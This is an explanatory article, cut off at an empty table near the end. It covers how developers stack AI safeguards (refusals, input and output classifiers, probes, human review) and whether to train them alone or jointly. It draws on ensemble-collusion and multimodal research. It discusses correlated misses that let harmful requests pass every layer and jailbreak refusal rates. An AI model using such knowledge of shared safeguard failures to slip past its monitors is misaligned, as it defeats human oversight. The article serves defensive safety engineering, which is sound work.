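# Training AI safeguards to work alone or only in combination

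## What backup between safeguards means and how it is measured

AI safeguards are mechanisms that keep a language model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's computers. Developers usually put several safeguards, called layers, around the same model and add a rule that turns the layers' verdicts into a decision. The layers and the rule together are called the stack. Developers hope that when one layer fails, another will still stop the harm. Whether it does depends partly on how the layers are trained. A developer can train each layer to recognise harm by itself, or train the layers together so that only their combined verdict has to be right.

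The usual layers of safeguards act at different points. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Input classifiers check what the user writes, and output classifiers check what the model replies. Researchers call such a classifier a guard model if it is itself a language model. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Finally, people review what the automatic layers have flagged.

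OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the protections around a model with dangerous hacking skills, lists most of these: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline abuse detection. OpenAI had already added probes, which it called activation classifiers, to the safeguards of the preceding model, GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automatic monitoring inside the company also pages staff who can halt the model's work. Other developers layer safeguards in the same way. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the strategy's older name, defence-in-depth, and describes its purpose as limiting the damage when an individual safeguard fails.

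### The multiplication argument

The case for stacking safeguards rests on a calculation that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates with numbers. If safety depends on a single technique that fails one time in a hundred, the chance of harm is 0.01. Replacing it with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten lowers the chance to 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, provided that the failures are independent and harm occurs only when all ten fail at once. But if the ten techniques always fail together, the chance is 0.1, ten times higher than with the single technique. Dung and Mai were discussing methods of aligning AI systems, such as learning from human feedback, but the same calculation applies to classifiers around a deployed model.

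Suppose two layers, A and B, form a stack that blocks a request if either layer flags it. In a test on 1,000 harmful requests, each layer misses 100, a miss rate of 0.1. If their misses are unrelated, B also misses a tenth of the 100 requests that A misses, so 10 requests get past both. The joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that every layer misses, is then 0.01. If B is a copy of A, both miss the same 100 requests and the joint miss rate is 0.1. Each layer's test score is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from those scores which stack they have. If a test of the pair finds 40 requests that both layers miss, the joint miss rate is 0.04, which is less than half the rate for one layer but four times the rate expected if the misses were unrelated.

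### Sufficient alone, missing different cases, informative together

People use "backup" for at least three properties, and a stack can have any of them without the others.

A layer is sufficient alone if it catches harm at an acceptable rate with every other layer removed. If a developer accepts a miss rate of 0.1, both A and B are sufficient alone, however much their misses overlap. Dung and Mai include this property in their idea of redundancy, in which each technique "is meant to be sufficient to ensure safety".

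How much two layers overlap in what they miss is separate from whether each is sufficient alone. Two layers can each be sufficient and still miss the same requests. Suppose again that B is a copy of A. B never catches a request that A misses, so it provides no backup on difficult requests. It can still fully replace A if a server fault takes A offline, catching 900 of 1,000 requests. Layers can also miss different requests without either being sufficient alone. Suppose half of the 1,000 requests concern biological weapons and half concern hacking, and one layer catches all the biological weapons requests and none of the hacking requests, while the other does the reverse. Together they catch every request, but removing either layer lets 500 harmful requests through.

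Two signals are jointly informative if they reveal harm only when read together. The standard example is the exclusive-or, a logical rule that is true when exactly one of two things is true. *Bits and Pieces* (2020), a paper on how information divides among several sources, explains it with two coins and an answer that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The answer can be worked out from both coins, but one coin alone gives no information about it. In the equivalent example for safeguards, signals X and Y are each on or off, all four combinations are equally common, and a request is harmful exactly when the signals differ.

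| Signal X | Signal Y | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | no |
| off | on | yes |
| on | off | yes |
| on | on | no |

Half of the requests are harmful whether X is on or off, so a classifier that reads only X can do no better than chance, no matter how long it trains or how much data it trains on. The same is true of a classifier that reads only Y, but one that reads both can classify every request correctly. Information theory measures this difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calculates that each signal alone carries 0 bits about the answer, while the pair carries 1. Information that signals carry only in combination is usually called synergy.

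Pure exclusive-or is an extreme case, and real requests seem closer to mixtures. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) gives an example in which the target has three parts. X alone reveals the first, Y alone reveals the second, and the third is the exclusive-or of two more bits, one held by each source. A layer that reads only X would look useful because it gets its own part right, and its developer could easily fail to notice that X doesn't reveal the whole answer. OpenAI's Astra system card describes something similar in test conversations about self-harm and violence, where the user's intent is typically clear from the whole conversation but not from any single message.

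OpenAI called the stack around GPT-5.6 "more than the sum of its parts". Read literally, that phrase describes synergy, where signals are informative only together. With backup, the layers together catch less than the sum of what each catches alone. If A and B each catch 900 of 1,000 requests and miss independently, the pair catches 990 rather than 1,800, because both layers catch the same 810 requests. Those double catches seem redundant while both layers work, but they are the requests that the stack will still stop if either layer fails.

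### How process-safety engineers define a separate layer

Chemical engineers faced the same problem earlier and wrote rules for it. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an entry in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' process-safety glossary, defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop a chain of events from reaching a bad outcome "without being adversely affected by the initiating event" or by the action of any other layer. The entry lists seven attributes that a layer needs to qualify, including independence, reliability and regular auditing.

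British guidance is more concrete. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot overflowed and the vapour exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group, set up afterwards, published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* in 2009. The guidance accepts a protection layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. "Effective" means that the layer can detect the danger, decide what to do and do it in time, all without help from another layer. An alarm that rings when a tank is nearly full is not effective unless something also closes the valve, and the guidance treats an alarm alone as an improvement to some other layer. "Independent", in the simplest version of the method, means that the layers share no component. If two layers depend on the same sensor, valve or human operator, the site may count only one of them.

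*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reviewed the safety studies that fuel companies submitted under the guidance and found that inconsistent handling of dependencies was a common fault. In one of its examples, a supposedly independent alarm relies on the same operator who is already watching the tank fill, and who may not manage both jobs. In another, two alarm systems both work by closing the same valve, so both are useless if it sticks.

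Under the engineers' definition, then, a layer must be both sufficient and independent, and it is doubtful that some AI layers meet this standard. A probe, for example, reads the activations of the same model whose trained refusals it is supposed to back up. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that all seven safeguards in their test stack wrap the same network, so an input that pushes the network off its usual safe behaviour can disturb several of them together. A guard model with its own weights is more plausibly a separate layer.

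Using separate components does not guarantee that classifiers will fail independently. Two guard models that share no hardware may still let through the same requests, since some requests are hard for any detector of that kind. The industrial standard is not limited to shared parts and calls for designers to show, by a qualitative or quantitative assessment, that failures from a common cause are sufficiently unlikely. An engineer can start that assessment for a valve from a list of the ways valves fail, but no comparable list exists of the ways a language classifier can misread a sentence. Developers therefore have to test classifiers on actual requests to find which failures they share.

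### What each training objective rewards

A valve has its properties by design. A learned safeguard gets them from its loss, the number that training pushes down. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, write out the two candidates for an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose predictions are averaged into one. Call the networks' predictions f₁ to f_M, the correct answer y, and the penalty for a wrong prediction L. The per-layer objective is the average of the individual losses:

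(1/M) × [L(f₁, y) + L(f₂, y) + … + L(f_M, y)]

The joint objective is the loss of the average prediction:

L((f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)/M, y)

The joint objective averages the members' scores before applying the penalty, while the per-layer objective penalizes each score and then averages the penalties. This difference in order can greatly change the loss. Suppose two members each give a request a harm score, the right score is 1, and the penalty is the squared error. In the first pair, both members answer 1, and in the second, one answers 3 and the other −1. Both pairs average to 1, so the joint objective gives both a loss of 0. The per-layer objective gives the first pair 0 and the second pair 4, because each member of the second pair is off by 2. Switching off one member of the second pair changes the stack's verdict from 1 to either 3 or −1.

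The joint objective does not correct such a pair because, with squared error, every member receives the same correction, proportional to the error of the average. Once the average is right, that correction is zero, however wrong the individual members are. Under the per-layer objective, each member's correction depends on its own error and continues until that member is right.

The per-layer objective rewards sufficiency directly. It does not reward layers for missing different requests, so a second layer can duplicate the first without penalty. It also cannot teach a layer to catch an exclusive-or harm if that layer reads only one of the two signals. The joint objective rewards a layer for covering another's misses and can use signals that are informative only in combination. However, it does not require any layer to be useful alone, so it permits co-adaptation, in which a layer comes to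 depend on another during training. It does not necessarily cause co-adaptation, because some solutions with low joint loss have layers that are all excellent alone. Experiments are needed to show which kind of solution a real training run finds.

An ensemble is also a simplified version of a safeguard stack. Its members are networks of the same kind, with the same input and type of output, and their predictions are averaged. In a stack, one layer may produce a probe score and another a written refusal, and one alarm is often enough to block a request. The joint objective can still be defined for a stack, as a loss on the verdict that the combining rule produces. But the cancelling scores of 3 and −1 arise from averaging. In a stack that blocks on any single alarm, layers can become dependent in a different way, when one doesn't learn to flag a class of requests that another already flags.

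### Counting the misses that two layers share

In the earlier example, A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 requests. Both miss the same 40, only A misses another 60, only B misses a different 60, and both catch the remaining 840.

The simplest measure is the chance that B misses a request that A has missed. Here, that chance is 40 out of 100, or 0.4. B's miss rate over all requests is 0.1, so B is four times as likely to miss a request that A has missed as one picked at random.

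Error correlation puts the overlap on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For two layers with miss rates p1 and p2, Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact identity:

joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + correlation × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the result of the multiplication argument, and the second is what that argument leaves out. For A and B, 0.04 = 0.01 + correlation × 0.09, so the correlation is 0.33. Four times as many harmful requests get through as multiplication would give, even though a correlation of 0.33 is usually considered mild. This happens because p1 × p2 is tiny when miss rates are low, so even a modest second term can be much larger.

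Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that adding B helps whenever it blocks anything that A admits, so a second layer can be useful even when the correlation is positive. The gain is A's miss rate times the chance that B catches what A missed. Here that is 0.1 × 0.6, or 60 requests in 1,000. If the layers were independent, the gain would be 90.

A third measure turns the joint miss rate back into a number of layers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, introduced it for gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run. It asks how many independent layers, each as leaky as the typical layer in the stack, would let through the same share of harm:

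equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

The geometric mean of two miss rates is the square root of their product, which for A and B is 0.1. The formula gives ln(0.04)/ln(0.1), or 1.4, so the developer's two layers provide as much protection as 1.4 independent layers.

| Requests that A and B both miss | Chance that B misses what A missed | Error correlation | Equivalent layers | Requests that B adds to the catch |
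|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent) | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 60 |
| 100 (identical) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table is easy to interpret because A and B have equal miss rates. Both measures can mislead when the rates differ. Suppose one layer misses 20 requests, another misses 200, and all 20 are among the 200. The weaker layer then adds nothing to the stronger one. Yet their correlation is only 0.29, lower than for A and B, because two layers with different miss rates can never reach a correlation of 1. Their count of equivalent layers is 1.42, slightly better than for A and B. Yang therefore reports a floor beside every figure, which is the value the count would take if the best layer's misses all lay inside every other layer's. The unequal pair's floor is 1.42, the same as its count. The floor for A and B is 1, so their count of 1.4 is a real gain.

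All of these figures depend on what counts as a miss, which is less clear when people are among the safeguards. One of the AI judges that Yang tested often answered "review", which passed the decision to a human. Its miss rate on 560 dangerous actions was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not. The lower figure is right only if someone is available to read the referrals.

The identity also requires that both layers judge the same input, and Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the most natural experiment breaks this condition. In that experiment, a tester designs one attack against layer A and another against layer B, notes which harmful goals each attack achieves, and correlates the two lists. The result shows whether an attacker who can tailor the prompt to each layer achieves the same goals against both, but not whether any one prompt gets past both, since B may catch the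 very prompt that fools A. Layers in deployed stacks also often run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one receives. Measuring the rate of harm that a deployed stack lets through therefore requires attacking the assembled stack.

### The removal test

Solo accuracy is the easiest number to get, and developers publish it. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model. According to the system card, its own jailbreak tests ran without the production safeguards and so measure one layer of the stack. Such numbers help show whether refusal training is sufficient alone, but they don't measure what refusal training and the classifiers add to each other.

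Choosing a layer by its solo accuracy can even make the stack worse. A layer that misses only 50 requests, all of them among A's 100, misses half as many as B. But if it replaces B, the stack lets through 50 requests instead of 40. In a real case Yang found, adding a pack of cloud-service rules to a layer of hand-written rules cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the dangerous actions that stacks of three AI judges had let through.

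Low correlation is also a poor basis for choosing layers. A layer that flags one request in ten at random has no correlation with layer A, but it adds only 10 catches, a sixth as many as the correlated layer B. The biology and hacking specialists have the lowest possible correlation, −1, but the stack loses half its protection when either fails.

The removal test measures backup directly by switching off one layer and recording how much worse the rest perform. With B off, the misses rise from 40 to 100. They would rise from 10 to 100 for independent layers and from 0 to 500 for the specialists, and would not rise at all for copies. Jeffares and colleagues apply the test to ensembles by dropping a random fraction of the members, repeating this 100 times for each model and averaging the increase in error. They use it to test for dependence between members, reasoning that if some members have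 been cancelling another's large errors, removing them will increase the ensemble's error.

The same result can have different causes. If the number of missed requests doesn't change when B is removed, B may be a copy of A or may be doing nothing. Removing A instead distinguishes the two, because a copy would still catch what A caught and a useless layer would not. A large rise is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer trains the pair jointly, and it too misses 40 requests, but A misses 600 with B off. Only 60 of the 560 additional misses reflect what B contributes, because A missed just 100 when it had learned to work alone. The other 500 occur because A has come to depend on B.

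Separating the 60 from the 500 requires a baseline, which is the same layer trained alone on the same data and tested on the same requests. Ensemble researchers can easily produce one by training their networks twice. No published study appears to have trained one stack of language-model safeguards under both objectives and then removed its layers one at a time.

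## How a shared loss makes the members of an ensemble depend on each other

Researchers have made that comparison with ensembles. Suppose two networks answer 4 and 16 when the true value is 10. Their joint loss is zero, like that of the earlier pair that answered 3 and −1, but if either network fails, the squared error rises to 36.

### Splitting the ensemble's loss in two

With squared error, a little algebra connects the loss of an ensemble to the losses of its members. Let f̄ be the average of the M predictions f₁ to f_M, and let y be the true value. Each member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's own error:

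fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of (fⱼ − f̄), which is zero because distances above and below a mean cancel. That leaves:

average of (fⱼ − y)² = average of (fⱼ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)²

Rearranged, this becomes:

ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity

Under squared error, an ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their answers from the mean answer. If two members answer 4 and 16 and the correct answer is 10, the average loss and the diversity are both 36, so the ensemble's loss is 0. This equation dates from the 1990s. Jeffares and colleagues extend it to other losses by defining diversity as the average member loss minus the ensemble loss.

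Diversity also fixes how much an averaged ensemble suffers when members drop out. If k of the M members remain, chosen at random, the expected squared error rises by:

diversity × (M − k) / (k × (M − 1))

When the pair loses one member, the fraction is 1 and the rise is the full 36. When an ensemble of ten loses four, the fraction is about 0.07. Larger ensembles therefore tolerate more diversity, but the damage is always proportional to the diversity.

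High diversity can be helpful, as when members make genuine mistakes in different directions and averaging removes some of them. But two networks that have both learned to answer 10 would also have high diversity if one always subtracted 6 and the other always added 6. Jeffares and colleagues call this second pattern learner collusion. Gradient descent can produce it without any planning by the networks.

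To study the ground between the two objectives, they blend them with a weight β:

(1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss

Substituting the decomposition turns this into average member loss − β × diversity. At β = 0 each member trains independently, and at β = 1 only the loss of their average answer counts. The pair that answers 4 and 16 has a blended loss of 36 at β = 0, 3.6 at β = 0.9 and 0 at β = 1. For any β below 1, the loss still pulls both answers towards 10, but the pull can be very weak. For a similar blend, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) calculate in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* that, close to the solution, the loss curves 1/(1 − β) times as sharply when the average moves as when the members move apart around it. At β = 0.99 the ratio is 100, so plain gradient descent corrects the average long before it corrects the members.

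The loss has no minimum when β is above 1. If the two members answer 10 − d and 10 + d, their blended loss is (1 − β) × d², which at β = 1.5 is −18 for d = 6 and −1,800 for d = 60. Training could keep lowering the loss forever by driving the answers apart, without improving their average. Jeffares and colleagues prove the same for other losses, including those of classifiers that average their probabilities. If one classifier is right and the other's probability for the right answer shrinks towards zero, their average stays near one half and its loss stays finite, while the failing member's loss grows without limit. Any method that rewards disagreement therefore has to keep the weight on that reward within this limit on β.

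### What joint training did to image classifiers and small regressors

Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of each of eight network designs from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, once jointly and once separately. They compared the accuracy of the combined predictions, which is what joint training optimises. Separate training gave higher accuracy for all eight designs, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. The table gives the smallest gap, the largest and one in between.

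| Network design | Members | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

All members were present in these tests, so backup does not explain the gap. To find out what had gone wrong inside the ensembles, the researchers trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on smaller problems, where the task was to predict a number from a table of data. They trained ten times at each of eleven values of β from 0 to 1 and looked for three symptoms of collusion.

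The first was excessive diversity. It stayed low for most values of β, then rose sharply as β approached 1. On a weather dataset it reached many times the ensemble's squared error. An appendix to the paper offers a reason for the jump. With squared error, training on the blended loss is equivalent to training each member alone on a target shifted to compensate for the ensemble's current error. If the average is 1 too high, each member's target is 1 below the true value at β = 0.75 and 9 below at β = 0.99. The shift grows without limit as β approaches 1.

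The second symptom was constant bias. The researchers calculated how far each member's predictions were above or below the ensemble's on average, and subtracted that offset. The offsets add up to zero, so subtracting them doesn't change the combined prediction, but near β = 1 it typically removed about half of the diversity. That half was the "subtract 6, add 6" pattern and carried no information about individual cases. The other half could be real specialisation or offsets that vary from case to case and still cancel, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

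The third symptom was dependence. In the removal test from the previous section, dropping 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at test time did little harm at most values of β but a great deal near 1. The result is clear, but it is weaker independent evidence than it looks. With squared error and a plain average, the formula above already implies that random removals hurt in proportion to diversity, so an ensemble with the first symptom must also have the third. The bias test, not the removal test, distinguishes collusion from useful disagreement.

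One dataset, built from Facebook statistics, was different. Diversity rose sharply there too, but the ensemble's error on new data barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to a single column of the table that held nearly all the predictive information, so real diversity could not improve the predictions. The members had still become dependent on each other, and the combined score did not show it. A developer who tests only the full stack of safeguards could miss the same problem.

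Jointly trained ensembles also overfitted more. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images, the gap between their loss on training images and on new ones kept widening, while for separately trained ensembles it levelled off much lower. The researchers attribute this to colluding members acting as a single predictor, so that averaging them can't smooth out individual mistakes.

### Small networks gain from joint training and become brittle

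Webb and colleagues had already found more mixed results. Their blend has the same form as the one above, applied to networks whose logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) are averaged. The size of the members mattered most.

One extreme experiment used an ensemble of 256 tiny networks, each with four hidden units, to classify pictures of clothing. When the networks were trained separately, the ensemble got 16.3% of the pictures wrong, compared with 10.2% for a single network with about the same total number of parameters. Fully joint training brought the ensemble's error rate close to that of the single network, and training with β = 0.95 brought it to 10.3%. A network with four hidden units can't learn the task by itself, so joint training sacrifices little individual accuracy and can make the ensemble much more accurate.

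Large networks gave the opposite result. Four big DenseNets, a strong image-recognition design at the time, had an error rate of 17.8% on CIFAR-100 when trained separately and 22.1% when trained jointly. Sixteen smaller DenseNets did best at β = 0.5, an intermediate value among the four settings tested, with an error rate of 23.5%, compared with 25.0% for separate training and 29.6% for joint training. Jeffares and colleagues later found that small convolutional networks also had the lowest test loss at intermediate values of β. Their recommendation of separate training holds for networks that are individually capable of the task, but it shouldn't be generalized to every ensemble.

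Webb and colleagues noticed that in the large jointly trained ensembles, one member performed well and all the others badly. The member that was ahead after three passes through the data also dominated at the end. Once it fitted the training images closely, the joint loss was low and the other networks stayed near their random starting points.

The most useful result for backup comes from the 256 tiny networks. When they were trained separately, the ensemble lost little accuracy as members were removed, but it was inaccurate to begin with. Joint training made the ensemble accurate, but it degraded quickly as members went missing. Setting β to 0.99, which gives 1% of the weight to individual performance, prevented most of this dependence. The ensemble was then as accurate as the jointly trained one and kept its accuracy with more than half of its members switched off.

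### Co-adaptation inside a single network

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), which predates these experiments, describes a similar dependence among the hidden units of one network. A unit can learn a feature that helps only in combination with several other specific units. Many such arrangements fit a small training set almost perfectly, but most do worse on new data because the units have adjusted to one another on the training examples.

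Their remedy, dropout, switches off each hidden unit with probability one half every time the network processes a training example, so no unit can depend on any other being active. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network of this type was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and also hiding a random fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110. Hinton and colleagues point out that naive Bayes, an old statistical method, is an extreme case of this idea. It trains each input feature separately to predict the answer, then multiplies their predictions together. With very little data, it often beats logistic regression, which fits every feature in the context of all the others.

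Jeffares and colleagues applied dropout to whole ensemble members. They trained five ResNet-18s jointly on CIFAR-10 and left out a random 20%, 40% or 60% of them from each batch. Dropping enough members reduced diversity considerably, which indicates less collusion. Accuracy didn't improve, because each network trained on fewer images and was weaker on average. They report this as a failure, which it was for accuracy. It might still be useful to someone who wants the ensemble to work with a member missing, but weaker members also make poor backups. The 1% individual loss in Webb's experiment looks like the better tool, since every member still trains on all the data.

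### Language-model adapters, and a case where joint training wins

The closest experiment to jointly tuned safeguards appeared in November 2026. Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, attached eight adapters to one frozen language model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour, so each adapter acts as one ensemble member. The members answered multiple-choice questions, and the ensemble averaged the probabilities they gave to each answer. (The paper's β runs the other way; the weights here follow the convention used above.)

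With fully joint training, the ensemble built on the model Qwen3-4B answered 88.0% of new questions correctly, only slightly below the 89.6% reached by the best blended setting. Individually, its members had an average loss of 4.37 on the training questions, whereas uniform guessing, which gives equal probability to four answers, has a loss of 1.39. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a member can score worse than uniform guessing and still be right fairly often, but it would be a poor choice as the only remaining safeguard. On another model, Llama 3.2-3B, every member scored worse than uniform guessing throughout training, and three of the eight gave the same letter for every question in one test.

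Lin and colleagues attribute this to a different mechanism from collusion. When an ensemble averages probabilities, the joint loss divides the training signal for each example among the members in proportion to the probability each gives to the right answer. If one member gives it 0.9 and another 0.01, the second gets 0.01/0.91 of the signal, or about 1%, although it is the one that needs correcting. They call this responsibility starvation. Training each member on its own loss gives them all equal shares.

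Colluding members should fit the training data well but generalise badly, whereas starved members should fail to fit even the training data, which is what happened here. Joint training minimised the ensemble's loss directly, yet on Qwen3-4B that training loss ended at 0.261, compared with 0.020 when individual losses had a tenth of the weight and 0.004 after separate training. This doesn't refute the collusion explanation of the earlier experiments, which used other networks and mostly other losses, but it does mean that ensemble members can become useless alone in more than one way.

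Giving the individual loss a tenth of the weight helped here as well. Every Llama member became a reasonable predictor, and the ensemble's accuracy improved. When the researchers added the same term after one pass of joint training, the wide spread between the members' losses collapsed within about 20 steps. Doubling the ensemble to sixteen members made starvation worse under joint training but changed little under the blended loss. The researchers trained each setting only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain, though the pattern recurs on several models.

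A study of brain recordings suggests the opposite. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify speech sounds from magnetic signals measured outside the head. One recording is very noisy, so the study combines 10 or 100 recordings of responses to the same sound. Computing the loss on the averaged logits gave the best results in six of seven settings. With 100 recordings, a network trained this way identified which of 39 sounds was heard with 64.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 11.3% for a network trained on single recordings whose predictions were averaged afterwards. In the seventh setting, where a person imagined saying digits, training on single recordings did better, with 52.6% against 41.8%.

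Özdogan and colleagues also dispute the reasoning behind learner collusion. They argue that if the ensemble's loss stays the same, any increase in diversity comes with an equal increase in the average member loss, so the joint objective doesn't reward inflating diversity. Their algebra is correct. The loss neither rewards nor penalizes diversity at β = 1, and rewards it only above 1. But without a penalty, training can still leave the pair at 4 and 16.

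Their setting also differs from an ensemble in that a single network processes all the recordings, which may explain the success. If the network adds 6 to its score for one recording, it adds 6 for the next one too, so the offsets add up instead of cancelling, and the simplest form of collusion is impossible. There are also no separate members to lose, only fewer recordings to process. When the researchers tested the network on single recordings, joint training had improved its accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on another, but its confidence was consistently less reliable. That would matter for a safeguard that has to decide alone whether a score is high enough to block a request.

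Training each member on its own loss doesn't guarantee that it will work well alone either. *TabM*, a method for tabular data, averages the predictions of 32 small networks that share most of their weights, and trains them on the mean of their individual losses. *TabM* (2024) reports that each network looks overfitted by itself compared with an ordinary network, but that their average generalises much better. A per-layer objective similarly trains every safeguard layer to be right alone on the training data, so only testing each layer alone on new data can show whether it works by itself.

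Some researchers want members to specialise. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (*Soft Specialists*, 2026) train adapters partly jointly so that different members take on different examples, which helps when the training data are contradictory. Losing such a specialist would reduce the ensemble's coverage even without any collusion.

### Which safeguard stacks resemble these ensembles

The results apply best to stacks whose layers feed a single score that the developer trains as a whole, such as several probes on one model with one loss computed on the sum of their outputs. Because the outputs are summed, one probe can score a class of harmful requests far too low as long as another scores it equally too high. If the second probe goes offline, the threshold for blocking is wrong for that whole class. Probes are also small, so they are closer to Webb's tiny networks than to the large ones.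 Joint training might well make them more accurate together, but it is also likely to make them brittle. Adapters on a shared guard model would be closer still to the experiment by Lin and colleagues. The starting point matters there because members that already give the right answer a fair probability keep a larger share of the training signal. In their results, stronger base models needed less individual loss to match the accuracy of separate training.

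Many real stacks have no shared loss. A company may train its model to refuse, buy a guard model from a supplier and have people review the flagged conversations. The guard model's weights were final before it joined the stack, so gradient descent can't have adapted it to the other layers. The layers can still come to depend on each other later, when the developer adjusts their settings to improve the combined result. For example, if the developer raises the guard model's threshold because a probe catches the borderline cases, the guard model will miss those cases when the probe fails. Ensemble builders also have to choose whether to tune members individually or together, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the trade-offs.

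Stacks that block on any alarm lie somewhere in between. Their layers' scores can't cancel, but something close to starvation still happens. A yes-or-no alarm provides no usable gradient, so suppose the developer trains on each layer's probability of missing a request and treats the misses as independent. If layer A misses a harmful request with probability a and layer B with probability b, the stack misses it with probability ab, and the usual log loss is −ln(1 − ab). The strength of the correction to b is a/(1 − ab), which is about 0.01 when a = 0.01 and b = 0.5. If B trained alone, it would be 1/(1 − b), or 2. Training in the stack therefore corrects B about 1/200 as strongly, because A already catches the request.

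For harmless requests, by contrast, the log loss splits into a separate term for each layer, because the stack lets a request through only if both layers do. The loss therefore penalizes B in full for its own false alarms, whatever A does. Together, the two halves of the loss push B not to flag requests where A is strong, even though B was supposed to be the backup for those requests. This is a deduction from the formula, and no one seems to have tested it on a real stack.

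An experiment with error-correcting codes suggests that this kind of training can work well, at least while every member is running. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026) uses ensembles of decoders, programs that repair messages damaged in transmission. It trains the decoders together on the result of the best one, much as a stack that blocks on any alarm needs only one layer to succeed. This gave the lowest error rate of the belief-propagation methods it compared. However, each decoder may cover only part of the problem, so the result doesn't show how well an ensemble would work if one were missing.

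A developer training such a stack jointly can keep some per-layer loss in the objective, as the ensemble researchers did. In the example with a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, giving a tenth of the weight to the average of the two layers' own losses raises the correction to B from about 0.01 to 0.11, so B would keep learning to catch requests that A already catches.

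## How one kind of input crowds out another in joint training

The members of an ensemble usually read the same input, but safeguard layers often read different ones. One may read the user's prompt, another the model's reply and a third the model's activations. The closest research concerns multimodal networks, which combine different kinds of input, such as sound and video. In a common design, a separate encoder turns each input into a list of features, and a final layer, the head, combines the features into one prediction. Training adjusts the encoders and the head together to reduce a single loss on that prediction. Often one encoder learns well while the other learns much less than it would if trained alone.

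### How the easier input uses up the gradient

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, trace the problem to a term that both encoders share. If the head is a single linear layer, the network's score for each possible answer is a sum:

score = contribution from sound + contribution from video + constant

With the usual log loss, the correction to either encoder starts from the same number for each answer. That number is the probability the network gives the answer, minus 1 if the answer is correct. It depends only on the sum of the two encoders' contributions, so once one encoder is doing well, the other gets almost no correction, even if it has learned nothing.

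Suppose there are two possible answers and the video encoder contributes nothing yet. If the sound encoder also contributes nothing, the right answer has a probability of 0.5 and the shared error is 0.5. If the sound encoder favours the right answer by 5 points, the probability is 0.993 and the shared error is 0.007. The video encoder's correction is then about 75 times weaker, although it still needs just as much training. Du and colleagues, whose work is described below, call this modality laziness. It differs from learner collusion, where members make large errors that cancel out, because here the video encoder has learned little.

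*Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of information. Once the sound encoder fits the data well, the loss can approach zero even if the video encoder supplies only what the sound lacks. This is bad for backup, which depends on information that both inputs carry. If a barking dog is both audible and visible, for example, the joint loss does little to train the video encoder to recognise the dog once the sound encoder can.

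### Single-input features and paired features

Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, distinguish two kinds of feature. A network can learn a single-input feature from one input alone. In their formal version, the correct label is +1 or −1, and the feature has the same sign as the label with some probability, the opposite sign with a smaller probability, and is otherwise zero. A paired feature has one part in each input, and the product of the two parts' signs indicates the label. Multiplying signs is the exclusive-or from the first section, so a network needs both inputs to learn a paired feature.

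They then prove that joint training learns fewer single-input features than separate training. The proof assumes that a network learns the most predictive features first and stops when it makes no more errors on the training data. Suppose a sound-only network and a video-only network each need ten features to reach that point. A joint network can choose the strongest features from both lists, so it needs at most ten in total. If eight of them come from the sound, the video encoder learns two features instead of ten. Paired features also count toward the ten. The proof also implies that averaging two separately trained networks beats joint training unless the paired features make up for the single-input features that joint training skipped.

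Du and colleagues assume the learning order and the stopping point instead of deriving them, so the theorem needs experimental support. They trained networks both ways, froze each encoder, and trained a new linear classifier on its features. VGG-Sound contains video clips of 309 kinds of sound, and UCF101 contains clips of 101 human actions. Optical flow records how pixels move between frames.

| Dataset and encoder | Trained alone | After joint training |
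|---|---|---|
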